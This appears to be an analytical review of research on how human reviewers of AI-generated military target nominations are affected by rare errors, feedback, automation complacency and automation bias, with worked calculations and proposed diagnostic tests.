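*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a prevalence of around 50% with one of 30% or less, usually between 2% and 5%. When targets were rare, the criterion was higher by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from about 1.5 to 2.1. The difference in d' was 0.13 standard deviations and could easily be chance. Baddeley and Colquhoun had found the same pattern decades earlier, using disks.

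The true shift may be somewhat smaller, because the largest shifts came from small studies and Caruso and colleagues could get usable data for fewer than half of the eligible comparisons. Professional screeners and radiologists did not differ reliably from novices, so experience probably won't protect a reviewer from the shift.

People who search for rare targets also stop searching sooner. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, concluded that prevalence affects both how much evidence people need before calling an item a target and how long they look before giving up. A reviewer has less searching to do because the software has already drawn a box around the vehicle. But the reviewer still has to look for reasons to reject the nomination, such as a school sign or a market stall nearby, and may stop looking sooner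 if they seldom find any.

Fleck and Mitroff (2007) argued that many of the misses happen because people see the rare target but press the usual key too quickly. When people could correct their last answer, they caught these mistakes. An undo button might therefore help a reviewer who has approved forty nominations in a row. It would not prevent every miss, because in the harder luggage task people kept missing rare weapons even when they had to slow down and could correct themselves.

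In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute misses of rare targets mainly to lapses of attention. They tracked how often 60 people's minds wandered during searches in which targets appeared 10% or 50% of the time. If they are right, asking reviewers to reject nominations more readily would prevent few of the misses that occur when invalid nominations are rare.

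The effect may also differ between the analyst who watches video and the officer who approves targets. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* found that the target rate did not affect false alarms when people watched for targets in an unbroken stream. This is likely because they did not have to give an answer for each display. People who must answer every time can choose the more common answer when unsure, and so can a reviewer who must approve or reject each nomination.

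### What reviewers learn about their errors

The volunteers in the 2007 luggage experiment learned after each bag whether they had been right. This matters because Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every item made the shift in criterion larger by about one standard deviation. When targets are rare, nearly all the feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, so people learn to expect no target.

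Reviewers in a targeting cell may never learn which of their approvals were wrong, so they could be less affected than the volunteers were. The average shift remained sizeable in searches without feedback, but it disappeared in some experiments, including one where people watched for road hazards and another where novices and experts picked out cancerous blood cells.

Without feedback, the effect can even reverse when people sort items one at a time. As members of a category become rarer, people start to count doubtful cases as members. Reviewers who did this would reject more borderline nominations as the software improved. Nomination review is partly this kind of sorting task, since the software has already found the object and the reviewer has to decide what it is.

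However, reviewers can learn that errors are rare without feedback. Telling them that the software is right 98% of the time could have a similar effect, although Buser's baggage screeners needed experience as well. Craig's account of probability matching implies that reviewers without feedback may even think errors are rarer than they are. The laboratory evidence therefore makes a shift towards approval likely when reviewers know that errors are rare, but the size of the shift is uncertain when they don't.

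### Better software and fewer errors to catch

As software becomes more accurate, reviewers may approve a larger share of the invalid nominations but can still approve fewer of them in total. If 50 of 100 nominations are invalid and the reviewer misses 20% of them, as the luggage volunteers did, ten get through. If two are invalid and the reviewer misses 40%, an average of 0.8 get through. At those rates, the reviewer would have to receive about twelve times as many nominations from the more accurate software to approve as many invalid ones.

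This calculation assumes that the remaining errors are as easy to spot as the ones the software no longer makes. That was true in the luggage experiments, which used the same weapons and changed only how often they appeared. Better software will probably stop confusing trucks with trees before it stops confusing launchers with similar trucks. The reviewer would then see fewer errors, and those left would be harder to spot, so the catch rate could fall for a reason the prevalence experiments didn't test.

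Published accuracy figures for Maven come from tests reported in 2024. Tech Brew's *The automated war machine goes into hyperdrive* reports that the system made correct identifications about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, citing Bloomberg for the figures, adds that the training data emphasised deserts and that the success rate dropped elsewhere. Image recognition has improved since then, so neither figure reliably indicates the accuracy of the software that the American military used in Iran in 2026.

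The share of nominations that are invalid depends on how many real targets there are to find, so 60% accuracy doesn't mean that 40% of nominations were invalid. For example, if the software flags 60% of launchers and 1% of harmless trucks, the invalid share rises as launchers become rarer relative to trucks.

| Place | Launchers | Harmless trucks | Valid nominations | Invalid nominations | Share invalid |
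|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military depot | 100 | 100 | 60 | 1 | 2% |
| City | 10 | 1,000 | 6 | 10 | 63% |

With the same software, bad nominations would be very rare at the depot but would outnumber good ones in the city. A reviewer who had spent a week on depots could still expect errors to be rare in the city, and would approve too many nominations until they noticed the change.

### Not checking, and deferring after a check

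The software's good record can also change how reviewers treat it. A reviewer who has found nothing wrong with the last two hundred nominations may stop opening the supporting files. This is automation complacency, checking too little because the machine is usually right. Automation bias is giving the machine's recommendation too much weight against other evidence. A reviewer with this bias opens the file, sees signs that the vehicle is a civilian van, and approves the nomination anyway because the software labelled it a launcher.

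*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) quotes a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera reporting that people made more errors with automation that was constantly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. Complacency would explain this, because people who keep seeing a machine fail have a reason to keep checking it. But people would also make these errors if they checked just as carefully and gave more weight to the dependable machine. Researchers would need a record of what people looked at to tell the two explanations apart.

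The students in the two-hour drone simulation came to rely on their software less, but they had many chances to see it fail. A reviewer whose software fails less often might come to rely on it more.

Military accidents have involved both too much reliance on automation and too little. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents with Patriot missiles in 2003 that killed three people. An automated aid misidentified aircraft, and the operators usually left the system on its automated settings. In Kahn and colleagues' account, the crew of the USS Vincennes relied too little on automation when they shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The ship's combat system had identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

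### Random advice on whether to kill

An experiment can isolate automation bias by making people judge for themselves before they see the machine's answer. If they then change their minds, it can't be because they failed to look at the evidence. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) used this design in a simulation of drone strikes.

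In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds apiece, half with an enemy symbol and half with a civilian one. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say from memory which kind it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and the participant answered again and then decided whether to fire a missile. The robot had warned that it could make mistakes. Its opinions were random, and it disagreed with the participant half the time.

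In the first experiment, 135 people changed their identification in 58.3% of the cases where the robot disagreed. Their accuracy was 72.1% before its advice and 53.8% after it had disagreed. If their initial accuracy was the same in the rounds with disagreement, they gave up about 53% of their right answers and 72% of their wrong ones. They could tell to some extent when they had been wrong, but they still lost most of their advantage over guessing.

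In the second experiment, 423 people took part online and reversed 67.3% of the identifications the robot disputed. Holbrook and colleagues report that accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%, which is hard to reconcile with their other results. Reversing two-thirds of these answers at random would have left about 45% right. The lower reported figure suggests that people gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones, but their statistical analysis found the reverse.

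A humanlike robot was hardly more persuasive than a plain one. People still reversed 65.1% of disputed identifications when a machine with no human features gave its answer in a text box, which is closer to how targeting software presents its output.

The participants had little chance to discover that the advice was worthless, because nobody told them which answers were right. A person who was right 72% of the time would have disagreed with a perfect robot in three or four of the 12 rounds. The random robot disagreed in six, a difference few people would notice. Most participants thought the robot was better at the task than they were. Deferring to a better judge is sensible, so their mistake was assuming without evidence that the robot was skilled.

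The experiment is limited evidence about reviewers. Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task does not resemble real military identification, and participants could no longer see the evidence when the robot spoke, whereas a reviewer can usually look again. Participants were also less willing to reverse an identification of civilians than one of enemies. Every nomination labels an object as a target, so a reviewer who has seen a civilian van may resist more often than participants did on average.

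### Friendly and enemy aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn used a task whose answers people could check themselves. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to judge whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own side or an enemy, using the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, each person did ten rounds with 7 or 10 seconds to decide. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation from an AI system or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer.

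People changed their answers after 23% of recommendations. When the advice came from an AI, the predicted rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25% for those with a little more, and dropped to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as overconfidence in the technology among people who know a little about it. But switching also includes changing a wrong answer after good advice, so some of the switches at the peak could be useful corrections.

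In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at the U.S. Military Academy at West Point and compared their results with those of 702 members of the public from the earlier study who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. Across all the easier rounds with AI advice, whether the advice was correct or wrong, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of rounds and the public in 9.0%. When the advice was wrong, the predicted rates of following it were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores and age.

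Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, and call this algorithm aversion. That figure is probably misleading, because the analysis seems to include rounds in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer. The 236 cadets had 1,180 easier rounds, and AI gave advice in 44% of their rounds, which makes about 519 easier rounds with AI advice. The analysis covers 516. A cadet who answered correctly, received matching advice and kept the answer would then count as having rejected correct advice.

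The cadets' lower rate of following wrong advice is encouraging, and Kahn and colleagues suspect that military education helps. The comparison can't show this, because the cadets also took the test three years later and scored 77% in practice, compared with the public's 52%. The cadets changed 8.5% of their answers when the adviser had undergone extensive testing and 4.6% when it was still in testing. Trusting a better-tested adviser more is sensible, but it also means that a cadet who hears that a targeting tool is well tested will resist its remaining errors less.

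Participants deferred far less in the aircraft task than in Holbrook and colleagues' drone simulation. Part of the gap arises because the simulation's percentages cover only disagreements. The rest may arise because participants could see the features needed for the right answer in the easier aircraft rounds, while those in the drone simulation had only their memory of a symbol. If so, a clear image and a reference photograph would protect reviewers against automation bias as well as a loss of discrimination.

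Soldiers may say they distrust AI and still defer to it. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a military field study of AI advice on moral dilemmas, none of the participants with a robot adviser reported following it blindly, and several doubted that a computer could understand morality. But people are not always aware of what influences them, and they may trust a machine to identify a vehicle even if they doubt its moral judgment.

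None of these experiments lasted long enough to show whether people defer more as a shift goes on. They also reverse the order of events in target review, where a reviewer sees the software's answer first and may never form an independent one. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they see the advice. Reviewers can't do that with a nomination, because the nomination is itself the advice, but a cell could mix in some vehicles that the software had not flagged and ask reviewers to classify them all.

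### Four changes in one stream

A new tool can change the number of nominations, the share that are invalid, the time available to review each one and how similar they are. Suppose a reviewer receives 30 nominations an hour, 20% are invalid, and the reviewer catches 75% of those. Six invalid nominations arrive each hour and 1.5 get through. If the stream grows to 80 an hour and both percentages stay the same, 16 invalid nominations arrive and 4 get through. If the catch rate also falls to 60%, perhaps because the reviewer has less time for each nomination, 6.4 get through.

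Bad approvals rise by 4.9 an hour, from 1.5 to 6.4. Higher volume alone accounts for 2.5 of that increase. The lower catch rate would have added 0.9 at the old pace, and the remaining 1.5 comes from applying that lower rate to the additional nominations. If only the volume had risen, bad approvals would have gone from 1.5 to 4 an hour, and a commander might have blamed tired reviewers even though they were catching the same share as before.

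The stream could also grow because someone lowered the software's threshold for flagging an object, which would probably raise the share of invalid nominations. Suppose half of the 50 extra nominations are invalid. Then 31 of the 80 nominations the reviewer gets each hour are invalid, or 39%.

| What changes | Nominations an hour | Invalid | Caught | Invalid approved an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
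| Starting point | 30 | 6 (20%) | 75% | 1.5 |
| Volume only | 80 | 16 (20%) | 75% | 4.0 |
| Volume, and a lower catch rate | 80 | 16 (20%) | 60% | 6.4 |
| Lower threshold, same catch rate | 80 | 31 (39%) | 75% | 7.8 |
| Lower threshold, reviewer rejects more readily | 80 | 31 (39%) | 80% | 6.2 |
| Lower threshold, and a lower catch rate | 80 | 31 (39%) | 60% | 12.4 |
| More accurate software, and a lower catch rate | 80 | 4 (5%) | 60% | 1.6 |

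The low-prevalence effect works in the reviewer's favour when the threshold drops. Bad nominations become common, so the reviewer should reject more readily and might catch 80% of them, a larger share than before. More would still get through than if bad nominations had stayed at 20% of the total. For a reviewer with a d' of 2, bad nominations would also rise from about 6% of approved nominations to about 13%.

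With more accurate software, the reviewer catches a smaller share of the bad nominations but lets through about as many as at the start, although the stream is almost three times as large. To keep that number from rising at that pace and catch rate, the software would have to cut the invalid share of nominations from 20% to about 5%.

Similarity is harder to quantify. A lower threshold could add blurred or partly hidden vehicles, which are harder to judge, or vehicles that only faintly resemble launchers, which are easier to reject. Software also tends to repeat its mistakes. If it mistakes one model of bus for a launcher, the reviewer may see that bus thirty times in a day. The reviewer's judgement of the first one may carry over to the rest, so an average catch rate could hide long runs of success and failure.

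### Telling the causes apart

Growing caution, rare errors, complacency and automation bias all lead reviewers to reject fewer nominations, both invalid and valid. In signal detection theory, most of that drop would appear as a higher criterion for rejection, whatever its cause. Timing and a few deliberate changes to the work can help tell the mechanisms apart.

| Cause | Invalid nominations rejected | Valid nominations rejected | When it appears | What should reverse it |
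|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of sensitivity over a watch | Fewer | As many or more | Gets worse during a watch | Rest |
| Growing caution over a watch | Fewer | Fewer | Gets worse during a watch | Rest, at least partly |
| Rare errors | Fewer | Fewer | Once reviewers learn the share, then level | A larger share of invalid nominations |
| Too little time | Fewer | More | From the first nomination, whenever the queue is long | More time for each |
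| Complacency | Fewer, even obvious ones | Fewer | Grows with the software's good record | Visible failures by the software |
| Automation bias | Fewer | Fewer | From the first nomination | An independent judgment before the software's answer |

In the first half-hour of a shift, it is especially hard to tell a vigilance decrement from a reviewer learning that errors are rare. Buser's screeners took about 20 minutes to adjust to a new share of threats, and the vigilance decrement takes roughly as long to develop. Either would therefore make a reviewer who has just moved to a more accurate tool more reluctant to reject nominations over that period. If the cause was a vigilance decrement, half an hour's rest should restore the rejection rate. If the reviewer had learned that errors are rare, the rate should stay low after the rest and recover only when bad nominations became more common.

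A cell could test for reliance by showing reviewers the same images with and without the software's label. If they catch more invalid targets without the label, the label is influencing them. A record of which files they opened would help to distinguish complacency from automation bias, since a complacent reviewer approves a target without opening the files, while a biased one opens them and approves it anyway. Decision times are less useful, because reviewers also speed up when errors are rare and when the queue is long.

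Such tests are slow because invalid nominations are rare. In the earlier example, detecting a 20% loss of d' required about 215 invalid nominations from each end of the shift. At 5% prevalence, that means reviewing about 4,300 nominations for each end, which takes about 54 hours at 80 an hour. A cell could shorten the test by planting known errors, as airports do with pictures of weapons, but this raises the share of bad nominations. If four of every 80 nominations are invalid and the cell adds eight planted ones, the share rises from 5% to nearly 14%. Reviewers who notice will reject more readily, so the test would overstate their ability to catch bad nominations on an ordinary day.

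The same distortion could be useful as a remedy. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven ways Wolfe's group tried to help people find rare targets, including slower responses and a second searcher. The only one that worked was inserting short bursts of searches with many targets and giving feedback only during those bursts. People then caught more rare targets but also raised more false alarms, which in a targeting cell would mean rejecting some valid nominations.
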